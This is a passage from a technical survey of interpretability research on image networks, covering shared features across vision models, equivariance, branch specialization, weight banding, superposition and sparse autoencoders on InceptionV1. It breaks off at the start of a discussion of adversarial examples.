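A follow-up looked at much larger vision transformers. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied three series of models: OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and Pixio, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They compared each model with an image generator of similar size and kept only pairs of units that were each other's closest match. If $x$ is the average number of units in the two models, the number of matches was roughly

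$$|R|=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so the share of units that match is about 40% of the smaller model's. Untrained networks had very few matches, which rules out the explanation that the method finds more pairs just because there are more units to compare.

The matched units also became easier to interpret as the models grew. Dravid and colleagues showed a language model the 20 images that most activated each OpenCLIP unit and asked whether the images had one thing in common. In larger OpenCLIP models, the answer was yes more often for matched units and less often for the rest. If this holds generally, a catalogue of interpretable units shared between networks would keep growing as networks get larger, but it would describe a smaller part of each network.

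This study measured how many units match, not which early features they represent. The main evidence on early features in transformers comes from Ghiasi and colleagues, whose pictures showed edges and textures in the first layers. These pictures suggest a broad similarity to convolutional networks, but they don't establish that a transformer has a complete family of curve detectors, or that it builds them as InceptionV1 does.

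### One set of features for several networks

If networks spread the same feature over different numbers of units, comparing single units will miss it. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by training one sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers together: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captioned images) and a classifier trained on ImageNet. The method turns the activations $a_i$ of one network into a short list of active features $z$, and then uses that same list to reconstruct the activations of all three:

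$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E_i(a_i-b_i)\big),\qquad \hat a_j=D_j\,z\quad\text{for each network } j$$

Here $E_i$, $b_i$ and $D_j$ are learned, and TopK keeps only the largest values. The autoencoder had 6,144 features. A feature is useful for this task only if its value in one network helps predict the activations of the others.

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks. This is a loose test, because a feature could be active equally often in two networks but on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also checked how often each feature was active in the networks on the same part of the same image. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time.

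One shared feature responded to curves. Its visualizations contained curves in all three networks, although DINOv2 responded more strongly to large ones. Other features were specific to DINOv2, such as those for lines converging in the distance and for scenes tilted to one side.

The training method favours shared features, which partly explains why the researchers found so many. To see whether the features also appeared when the method did not favour them, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network. They found reasonably close counterparts for 38% of the features in the classifier, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, and for none in a random comparison. Some of the shared features therefore appear without joint training, but many appeared only when the training combined all three networks.

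Thasarathan and colleagues studied each network's last layer, so their curve feature isn't directly comparable to InceptionV1's curve detectors in mixed3b. They also found a single feature for curves, whereas InceptionV1 has a family of detectors that each prefer a different angle. Their result makes it plausible that transformers have curve detectors like InceptionV1's, but doesn't prove it.

### Tests that would settle the question

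Researchers could compare networks much more directly with drawn images that already exist. They could feed DINOv2, CLIP and several convolutional networks images of curves at every angle, and of patterns that are fine on one side and smooth on the other, then record the responses of single units and sparse autoencoder features at each layer. A real family of features would have members with different preferred angles that together cover the full circle. Untrained copies of each network should serve as a baseline, since even an untrained AlexNet had some units that looked moderately tuned to curvature.

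Researchers can't tell whether a transformer builds high-low frequency detectors the way InceptionV1 does just by reading grids of weights. They could instead identify early-layer features for high and low frequencies, then switch off each group and see whether the suspected detectors stop responding. If both groups were necessary and acted on opposite sides, the transformer would be using much the same method as InceptionV1.

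A similar experiment is possible in mice. Researchers would first show the drawn images to living mice and check whether different neurons prefer different directions of change. They could then use increasingly complete maps of the connections between neurons to see whether each of these neurons receives high-frequency signals from one side of its view and low-frequency signals from the other.

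## Which circuits and larger structures depend on architecture and training

A finding about InceptionV1 may be true of most networks that learn from photographs, or it may come from this network's design, its training or the pictures in ImageNet. The best way to find out is to change one of these, retrain the network and check whether the finding still holds. Researchers have done this for only a few findings, and for the rest they can only compare networks that differ in several ways at once.

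### Rotated, mirrored and rescaled copies

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are one case of a pattern that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe in many parts of InceptionV1. Many of its units detect the same thing as another unit, but rotated, mirrored, or at a different size or in a different colour. Mathematicians call a function $f$ equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

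$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is an image patch, $g$ is a rotation by 36 degrees, and $f(x)$ is the list of the ten activations. If the detectors were evenly spaced, rotating the patch would move each activation one place along the list. Since the real detectors are unevenly spaced and leave gaps, the equation holds only approximately.

The weights have the same rotational symmetry as in the curve circuit. If $W_{a\to b}$ is the grid of weights from unit $a$ to unit $b$, and $T$ replaces each unit with its rotated copy, then $W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$ is roughly $W_{a\to b}$ rotated by the same angle.

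Rotated copies of a detector are most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs become more common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. This is probably because a curve can appear at any angle in a photograph, whereas a dog is usually upright but may face either way. Copies for different sizes tend to be in different layers, with detectors for small circles early and detectors for large ones later.

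Some circuits create rotated copies of a feature, and others merge them. The network builds high-low frequency detectors by applying one pattern of weights at several angles. It does the reverse to detect a green spot surrounded by purple, combining green-purple contrast detectors of many orientations into a unit with no preferred angle.

Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images. They don't count the copies in each network, but they describe a related pattern in much simpler ones. A fully connected network learns the same edge filter separately at different positions. A convolutional network needs only one copy because it slides the filter across the image, but it still has to learn the rotated versions. The copies therefore seem to come from regularities in photographs, while the architecture determines which ones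 the network has to learn.

As a test, the team trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. In mixed3b, it formed detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur, as InceptionV1 does. People matched these families by eye, and the untuned network was very bad at classifying images. The experiment supports the team's list of families, but it doesn't show that rotated copies form on their own, because the network's design guaranteed them.

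A later method found many of the same families automatically. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on mixed3b. From the layer's response to one image, it had to predict the responses to 32 rotated and mirrored versions of that image. This gives each feature $i$ a long vector $d_i$, with one block of numbers per version, and rotating the feature just rearranges the blocks. Gorton then measured how similar two features are at their best alignment:

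$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(d_i,\;g\cdot d_j\big)$$

Two curve detectors at different angles have a high score because some rotation turns one into the other. Grouping features by this score produced clusters that largely matched the team's families. The method also showed that a line feature repeats after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full turn. These results make it less likely that the families were just a convenience for people, but Gorton applied the method only to InceptionV1.

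There is also a mathematical reason to expect such copies. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of weights makes every layer equivariant while computing the same function. The proof assumes that the network's function largely determines its weights. Real classifiers are only approximately equivariant, and they come closer for reflections than for rotations, because a mirrored photograph of a dog is as ordinary as the original but an upside-down one is rare.

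The amount of equivariance still varies between networks. According to *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, it increases with convolutions, lower capacity, and data augmentation. Other networks should therefore contain transformed copies of features too, but not necessarily as many as InceptionV1.

### Branches that specialize

In an ordinary layer, it is arbitrary which channel represents which feature. In InceptionV1's branched layers, however, similar units often gather in one branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares such a branch to a brain region. All 30 units in mixed3b that detect curves or shapes made of curves are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of 256 channels.

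If the nine units were scattered at random, the chance of their all landing in that branch would be

$$\frac{\binom{32}{9}}{\binom{256}{9}}=\frac{32}{256}\cdot\frac{31}{255}\cdots\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

or about 2.5 in a billion. For the 30 curve-related units, Voss and colleagues put the chance at less than 1 in $10^{20}$.

These figures exaggerate the evidence somewhat, because the researchers defined the groups after looking at the units. They could also have known each unit's branch from its number, since a block stacks its branches in order (in mixed3b, for instance, units 320 to 415 are in the 5×5 branch). But even if they had unconsciously left three similar units in other branches out of the colour group, the chance that at least nine of the twelve would land in the 5×5 branch is only about 4 in 10 million. Even if they could have picked the most striking of 100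 combinations of group and branch, the chance would be at most about 4 in 100,000. Loose grouping is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation. The 5×5 filters cover the largest area, so curve detectors might form there because large filters detect curves well. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features, yet the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has no colour detectors. If filter size were the only cause, the two branches should have specialized in the same things. This argument is reasonable, but the curves in mixed3a are smaller, so 3×3 filters may be large enough to detect them.

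Voss and colleagues suggest that specialization starts with a feedback loop. In mixed3b, the 5×5 filters receive only the 32 channels that their bottleneck passes on. If those channels happen to contain slightly more information about curves, the filters can detect curves better than other features, and training then favours passing on even more information about curves.

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop paper, tested branch specialization in small networks that took images of striped patches as input. One network had a convolutional branch and a fully connected branch, and was trained to predict the angle of the stripes and the average colour. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch handled the angle and the fully connected branch handled the colour, as one would expect from their designs.

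The researchers then gave a network two identical convolutional branches and trained it to estimate the stripes' angle and size. The branches still specialized, though less completely. The average squared error on angle was 0.008 with both branches working, 0.050 with only one of them, 0.272 with only the other, and 0.338 with neither. So branches can specialize even when their designs are identical, but when the designs differ, they help determine which branch does what. The branches shared the work more evenly when the researchers alternated between the tasks every ten passes through the data instead of every pass.

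Retraining InceptionV1 several times with the same filter size in every branch would test this directly. If curve detectors still gathered in one branch, but not always the same one, the feedback loop would be the better explanation.

### The same split in other networks

The oldest example is in AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge filters and the other detectors for broad areas of colour.

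Voss and colleagues report that this split reappears whenever someone retrains AlexNet. It also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, including networks trained on Places. These repeated results are much better evidence than the probability calculation, but they cover only colour in the first layers. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern was so faint that the researchers could not rule out noise. They had the impression that many networks contain a branch for curves, but had carefully examined only InceptionV1's.

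They also found signs of the colour split in networks without branches there. In a version of InceptionV1, they took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers, which record how strongly units connect but not whether they excite or inhibit each other. A singular value decomposition then broke this table into simple patterns:

$$|W|=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

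The $u_k$ and $v_k$ describe groups of units in the first and second layers that tend to connect to one another, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the table each pattern accounts for. The largest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The same network design trained on Places gave similar patterns.

This led to a prediction that a first layer with four branches would divide by fineness of detail as well as by colour, which the team confirmed by training such a network. The branches therefore seem to follow a division that also exists in networks without them, at least in the first layers. Colour and edge units form without a branched architecture, but they need one to separate into clearly marked groups.

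### Rechecking the branches with learned features

The curve result counts single units, but a feature can be spread over several units in different branches. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* initially used a sparse autoencoder trained only on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, on the assumption that each feature would stay within one branch. It also reports that autoencoders later trained on the whole layer showed this assumption was wrong.

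The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of its positively weighted units there. Some features had almost none, and many were spread over several branches. Features concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors, as Voss and colleagues had found. The branches are therefore only partly specialized, and studying one alone will miss parts of many features.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. The 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c seemed to specialize in animals at particular positions or facing particular directions. In mixed4d, features for animal parts scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a measure of how much of the feature was in the 5×5 branch, while colour features were concentrated in a 1×1 branch.

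The animal scores don't fully support Bozoukov's conclusion that most such features belong to the 5×5 branch. The score is a share of a feature's norm, or vector length. If this is the usual Euclidean length, a feature spread evenly over all 528 channels would score $\sqrt{64/528}\approx0.35$, because the 5×5 branch has 64 of them. A score of 0.4 would then be barely above that, while 0.6 would indicate moderate specialization. Bozoukov also presents selected examples rather than a full classification of the features.

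### Stripes in the last layer

Ludwig Schubert noticed another large-scale pattern by accident and at first took it for a bug. Visualizations of the weights from the previous layer to each unit in mixed5b, InceptionV1's last convolutional layer, show horizontal stripes. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet's.

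A unit with such stripes distinguishes above from below but hardly distinguishes left from right. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes compensate for the pooling that follows, which averages each channel over the whole image and so discards where a unit was active. The network can use the fact that sky was above grass only if a unit detects that arrangement before the averaging. AlexNet doesn't need such units because its fully connected layers can treat each position differently.

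To test this, Petrov and colleagues built a simplified network that reliably developed stripes, then retrained it with one change at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate all training images by 90 degrees | The stripes became vertical |
| Remove the final averaging | The stripes disappeared |
| Average along rows only, which preserves height | The stripes disappeared from the last layer but were clear in the layer before |

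The first result shows that the stripes come from the photographs, in which up and down matter more than left and right, not from a numerical error. The second supports the pooling explanation, although removing the average pooling also increased the number of weights in the final layer 49-fold, from about half a million to 25 million, and made the network overfit its training images. The third result surprised the researchers, and the pooling explanation doesn't obviously predict it.

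They then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 with the first two changes. Rotating the images had the expected effect in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Standard VGG19 doesn't average over the whole image, so its stripes must have some other cause as well.

Separate work shows that the proposed mechanism is at least possible. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to report which cell it was in. The network ended in global averaging, yet it was always right, even with 49 cells, because which channels were active still indicated the position. A version that shuffled the order of the channels after averaging was right only 21% of the time. Islam and colleagues did not study stripes, so their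 results don't show whether InceptionV1 uses its stripes this way.

### A prediction about residual networks

InceptionV1 has no residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In ResNets, these connections create a running total called the residual stream. Leaving aside the ReLUs and changes of grid size, the stream after $L$ blocks is

$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}f_l(x_{l-1})$$

where $f_l$ is the calculation inside block $l$. Voss and colleagues pointed out that the blocks resemble parallel branches whose outputs all go into the same sum. They predicted that the stream would be "unusually polysemantic" and advised researchers to study the units inside the blocks.

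Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured what each block does to each channel of the stream. Longon made one image that strongly activates the channel as it enters the block, $\hat x_I$, and another that strongly activates the block's own contribution to it, $\hat x_B$. If $O_c$ is the channel's activation after the addition, the mix ratio is

$$M_c=\frac{O_c(\hat x_I)}{O_c(\hat x_B)}$$

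A high ratio means the old feature passes through almost unchanged, and a low ratio means the block replaces it. If the ratio is near 1, the channel responds to both the old feature and the new one. Longon found all three kinds of channel. Blocks that shrink the grid mostly replaced the old features, while most of the others had a more even mixture.

A channel that appears polysemantic often responds to the same feature at two sizes. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) counted the channels that combine a small version of a feature from the residual stream with a larger version from the block. In two intermediate blocks, about 18% of channels met the criteria, including detectors for cylinders and spotted textures. InceptionV1 also has copies of a feature at different sizes, but it cannot merge them through a residual connection. The copies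 therefore seem to be general, while this way of combining them depends on the architecture.

To see whether the network uses these channels, Longon replaced their activations with averages and tested the network on enlarged photographs. After allowing for the difference on photographs of normal size, this reduced accuracy consistently but only slightly more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. Longon identified the channels only from feature visualizations, which may not show how they respond to ordinary photographs.

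Other researchers have found clearly polysemantic units in the last layer of ResNet-50's stream. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. In *PURE* (2024), a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units showed signs of having more than one meaning. These results don't confirm the prediction, because neither paper compares units in the stream with units inside the blocks.

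ResNet-50 would be a good network for that comparison. In its last blocks, the residual stream has 2,048 channels and the layers inside the blocks have 512, so the stream has more room to give each feature its own unit. If the stream's units were still more polysemantic than those inside the blocks, a likely cause would be the addition of each block's output to the stream.

### An untidy first layer

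InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than most. The Circuits team thought this was probably because the training signal had not reached them well, but had no way of knowing. To adjust an early weight, training multiplies the effects of every layer above it. If each of 21 layers passed on 80% of the signal, less than 1% would reach the bottom. The network's designers had also worried about this, and attached the two side classifiers partly to strengthen the signal.

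InceptionV1 was trained before batch normalization was common. A later version from the TF-Slim software library includes batch normalization and has cleaner first-layer filters. Olah and colleagues think batch normalization is probably the reason. But this compares only two trained networks, which may differ in other ways, and it can't rule out chance. Training the original design several times with and without batch normalization would give more convincing evidence.

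The untidiness is therefore probably not typical of image classifiers, or even of this architecture. The network still developed clean edge and curve detectors in later layers.

### Dogs and fur

InceptionV1 devotes many units to dogs, including those in the two mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right. Olah and colleagues found that these pathways are sensitive to position. The units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways merge, the weights extend in different directions for the two poses, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

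Mirrored pathways that later merge are an example of equivariance and could form for any object that faces left or right. But InceptionV1 probably has so many units for dogs, including some for differences as small as snout length, because it had to tell a hundred or so breeds apart. The same reason likely explains the units in mixed3b that detect parted fur, which the Circuits team thought were quite specific to ImageNet's focus on dogs.

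InceptionV1 filled DeepDream pictures with animals when it was trained on ImageNet and with buildings when it was trained on Places. The architecture was the same, so the later features must depend heavily on the training data. The comparison is weaker evidence about particular circuits, because nobody looked for mirrored pathways or fur detectors in the Places network. Retraining InceptionV1 on ImageNet without the dogs would show which units disappear and whether units for cats or cars replace them.

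### Units for ideas in CLIP

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, has very different late features from InceptionV1. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe a CLIP unit that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". They compare it with InceptionV1's unit 483, a general person detector that responds to faces.

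OpenAI reported that other units in CLIP respond to emotions, famous people, regions of the world and styles of art. One unit for the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, which OpenAI attributed to biases in images and text from the internet. Captions name people, places and ideas that ImageNet's categories don't cover, so training on captions rewards a network for representing them.

CLIP's ability to read also makes it easy to fool. Its finance unit responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the photograph as a piggy bank.

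The version they studied is a scaled-up ResNet-50, so it differs from InceptionV1 in size and architecture as well as training. The fairest test of the captions' effect would compare the late units of two ResNets of the same size, one trained on captions and the other on ImageNet categories.

The methods used to study InceptionV1 applied better to CLIP than the catalogue of InceptionV1's late features did. Feature visualization and dataset examples were enough to make most of CLIP's units easy to interpret. However, the researchers found no unit for San Francisco, even though CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken there. They suspected that the information was spread over many units.

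### What each finding depends on

| Finding | Where else researchers have seen it | What it probably depends on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, mirrored and rescaled copies | All natural-image networks the Circuits team studied; rescaled copies in ResNet18 | Photographs in general; architecture affects which copies the network must learn | Good that copies recur, weak on how many |
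| Colour and edges in separate branches | AlexNet, retrained copies, other branched networks | A branched architecture, which follows a division already in the weights | Strong, from repeated retraining |
| Curve units together in one branch | Other networks, by informal impression | A branched architecture, perhaps also filter size | Strong for InceptionV1, weak elsewhere |
| Stripes in the last layer | ResNet50, VGG19 and a simplified network | Upright photographs and pooling at the end of the network | Strong for photographs, moderate for pooling because of VGG19 |
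| A highly polysemantic residual stream | Predicted for ResNets; InceptionV1 has no such stream | Residual connections | Not directly tested |
| Untidy first-layer filters | Not in the TF-Slim version | Early training methods | Plausible, from one comparison |
| Many units for dog heads and fur | Fur detectors in a rotation-equivariant network, also trained on ImageNet | ImageNet's dog breeds | Plausible, but nobody has retrained the network without dogs |
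| Units for ideas and written words | Found in CLIP | Captioned images | Plausible, but architecture and size differ too |

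## What sparse autoencoders found that the study of single units had missed

Researchers usually looked for InceptionV1's features in other networks one unit at a time, because the Circuits team had described them that way. The team knew in 2020 that this description was incomplete, since some units respond to several unrelated things and nobody had a way to separate them. Other researchers later developed sparse autoencoders to do this in language models. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 and found features that even the long study of curve detectors had missed.

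### Cats, cars and dogs

Olah and colleagues argued that the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that activate unit 55 in mixed4e do not share some subtle property. Feature visualizations of the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

Units with several meanings make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each connects 25 pairs of meanings. Perhaps only one pair matters and the other 24 are side effects that other weights have to cancel, but the weight alone isn't enough to tell which pair matters. A chain of three such units has 125 possible routes through their meanings.

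The problem would be much easier if researchers knew which direction in each layer stood for which feature. Let $W$ be the weights between two layers at one relative position, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ in the earlier layer, and $e_j$ the direction that detects feature $j$ in the later one. Leaving aside the ReLU, the connection between the two features is

$$w_{i\to j}=e_j^{\top}W\,d_i$$

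which gives a separate number for each of the 25 pairs. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network in this way, or train networks that had no polysemantic units to begin with.

Olah and colleagues suspected superposition because mixed4c has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature across dog units. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture can't be due to difficulty in telling them apart. The researchers proposed that the mixing saves units for other features.

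### A small network with known features

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition does occur in networks small enough to check. Olah was one of the authors, and they cite the polysemantic units of earlier work as the origin of the idea. They generated the data themselves, so they knew what the true features were. The network had to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then reconstruct it:

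$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

One version of the network compressed five features into two numbers. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

A simplified pentagon, with five directions of length one, shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 adds $\cos 72^\circ\approx0.31$ to the reading for each neighbour and $-0.81$ to the other two. A bias of $-0.31$ removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for the real feature. But if the two features on either side of a third are present together, each has a reading of $1 - 0.81 - 0.31 = -0.12$, which the ReLU turns into zero. The absent feature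 between them has a reading of $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$, so it is the only one that appears in the output. Superposition is therefore a good way to store cars and dogs only if photographs rarely contain both.

The small networks also used more superposition when features were rarer. This is consistent with InceptionV1, which has a larger share of polysemantic units in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. In another experiment, many units had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and the weaker ones from a mixture. This may be one reason people could predict the extreme responses of ResNet-50's units but did much worse on more moderate ones.

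Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this would hold in real networks. They also used early InceptionV1 to illustrate what a network without superposition would look like, which later turned out to be too optimistic.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

One of their proposed remedies was to take an ordinary network and work out the feature directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this. Let $x$ be the activations of all the units in a layer at one position in an image. The autoencoder approximates them as

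$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. There are more features than units. Training adjusts $b$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $e_i$ to minimize

$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty makes features compete, because each one has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its activity.

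The pentagon shows why this can work. If usually only one of the five features is present, most of the data lie along five lines, one for each feature. An autoencoder that places its $d_i$ along those lines can reconstruct nearly every example using only one active feature, which keeps the penalty low. The method therefore needs features to appear separately at least some of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

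*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, credits two groups, led by Bricken and Cunningham, with showing that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from transformers. Elhage and colleagues had expected extracting them from large language models to be a major engineering challenge, but one person with limited computing power could do it for InceptionV1.

### The missing curve detectors

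For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on all five layers of early vision. They had from twice as many features as channels in conv2d0 to eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained on about 5 billion sets of activations. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton chose positions with strong activations more often. This saved computing time but probably made the method less likely to find features that are only ever weakly active.

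Gorton used drawn curves to test for curve detectors, as the Circuits team had done for the original ten units. Some features closely matched the known units. Others filled several gaps in the original family by responding to curves at angles where no unit did.

The autoencoders also split some units that had been hard to describe:

| Unit | What it responds to | Main features the autoencoder found in it |
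|---|---|---|
| 44 in conv2d1 | A mixture the Circuits team could not categorize | Changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts, edges |
| 376 in mixed3b | Object boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one specifically for fur, both at the same angle |
| 359 in mixed3b | Curves at two very different angles | Two detectors for single curves and one for both |

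The Circuits team had called unit 359 a "double curve" detector, but Gorton suspected that it was a product of superposition. Of the three features the autoencoder found for the unit, two responded to single curves, but one still responded to both. Either the double curve was a real feature or the autoencoder had not fully separated the two curves. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. Each time, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

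A hypothetical example shows why a stronger penalty could have this effect. Suppose a curve at the first angle activates unit 359 and one other unit, each with a strength of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the autoencoder has a separate feature for each unit, but only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ if one feature points along both. A stronger penalty therefore favours a feature for the whole curve over a feature for unit 359 alone. The result fits Gorton's explanation, but part of the trend comes from the penalty itself.

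Gorton, the paper's only author, describes it as a very early report. Gorton believes its examples are representative but doesn't defend that belief systematically. Gorton also trained autoencoders on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Since many features turned out to be spread across branches, these autoencoders must have missed some features and may have found only parts of others.

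### Whether the method finds features or creates them

An autoencoder produces as many directions as a researcher asks for, whether or not the network has that many features. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are real features, since a low training loss alone, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, does not imply interpretability. The sparsity penalty can also merge separate things. It favours one feature for a whole curve, and for the same reason it would favour one feature for "wheel on asphalt" if photographs usually showed wheels on asphalt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions several projects that investigated whether autoencoders learn such combined features or miss features that researchers expected.

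Researchers had already described some of InceptionV1's features by other means, so the model offers an independent check on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder was trained without labels for curves or angles, and without the drawings that Gorton used to test it. It still recovered known members of the curve family, and the new features it found responded to drawn curves in much the same way as the known ones, but at other angles. These results would be very unlikely if the method had invented the directions.

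The check is more convincing for the curve family as a whole than for each new member. If two neighbouring curve detectors have preferred angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the response of each falls off like a cosine, then

$$\cos(\theta-\theta_1)+\cos(\theta-\theta_2)=2\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\theta-\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)$$

The sum of two neighboring curve detectors responds most to a curve whose orientation is exactly halfway between theirs, so an autoencoder could produce a feature that fills the gap between them just by adding them. Such a feature would still be real in the sense that the layer contains the information and the next layer could use it. But it would be less of a discovery than an eleventh curve detector that works independently of the other ten.

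Evidence from the weights would help Gorton's case for the new features, which relies on dataset examples, feature visualization and drawn curves. The case for the original ten units included how the network builds them, how later units use them, and a copy of them built by hand. A useful next test would be to remove one new feature from the activations of mixed3b and run the network on images of circles and spirals. If the later units that detect these shapes stopped responding to the part of the outline at the removed feature's angle but responded normally to the rest, the network would be using that feature much as it uses the original ten.

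### Gaps that only a well-studied network could reveal

These results give critics of the InceptionV1 work a strong example. The Circuits team spent months on ten units, yet the same part of the layer contained curve features that the team had not described. Olah's estimate that the team understood about 80% of early vision also looks less impressive, because it was a percentage of units. If the layers contain many more features than units, the team may have understood a much smaller share of what the layers represent. That share can't be calculated, because the researcher chooses the number of features in an autoencoder.

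The team had already published plots that showed these gaps and listed the units it could not explain. Gorton could call certain curve features "missing" only because of those plots, and chose units 44 and 359 as test cases because the team had recorded them as puzzling. In a less closely studied network, the same autoencoder would have produced a list of curve features, but nobody would have known which were new.

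The earlier work was incomplete, but its descriptions of the curve units were largely right. The new features extend the family it described, and none of Gorton's examples suggests that the original ten units detect something other than curves.

### Later layers

Superposition should matter most in later layers, where more units are polysemantic. According to Bozoukov, Gorton also applied autoencoders to mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, and found interpretable features in its polysemantic units and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. Gorton called that study preliminary too.

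Bozoukov covered the layers between, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with a different kind of autoencoder. Ordinary autoencoders tend to have many "dead" features that almost never activate. In one trained on a language model, only 12 million of the 34 million features were in use. Bozoukov's version keeps the 32 most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. It has 16 features per channel, or 8,192 for a layer with 512 channels.

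Bozoukov used these features to trace a circuit through three layers. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, connect to a feature in mixed4c for animal faces, which connects to features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that the Circuits team had found by studying single units, in which pathways for left and right also merge. The circuit is one selected example, and Bozoukov does not report a test of whether removing the early features changes the network's output.

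Researchers could use the same autoencoders to revisit the examples that started this line of research. If superposition is the right explanation, the autoencoder for mixed4e should split unit 55 into separate features for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and the one for mixed4d should gather the scattered car signal into a single feature. They could then check whether that feature receives its input from the car detector in mixed4c.

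### Superposition and adversarial examples

If features overlap, an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify it. Suppose a target feature overlaps slightly with $m$ others. If $\epsilon_i$ is the overlap with feature $i$ and the attacker increases that feature by $\delta_i$, the false signal for the target is

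$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

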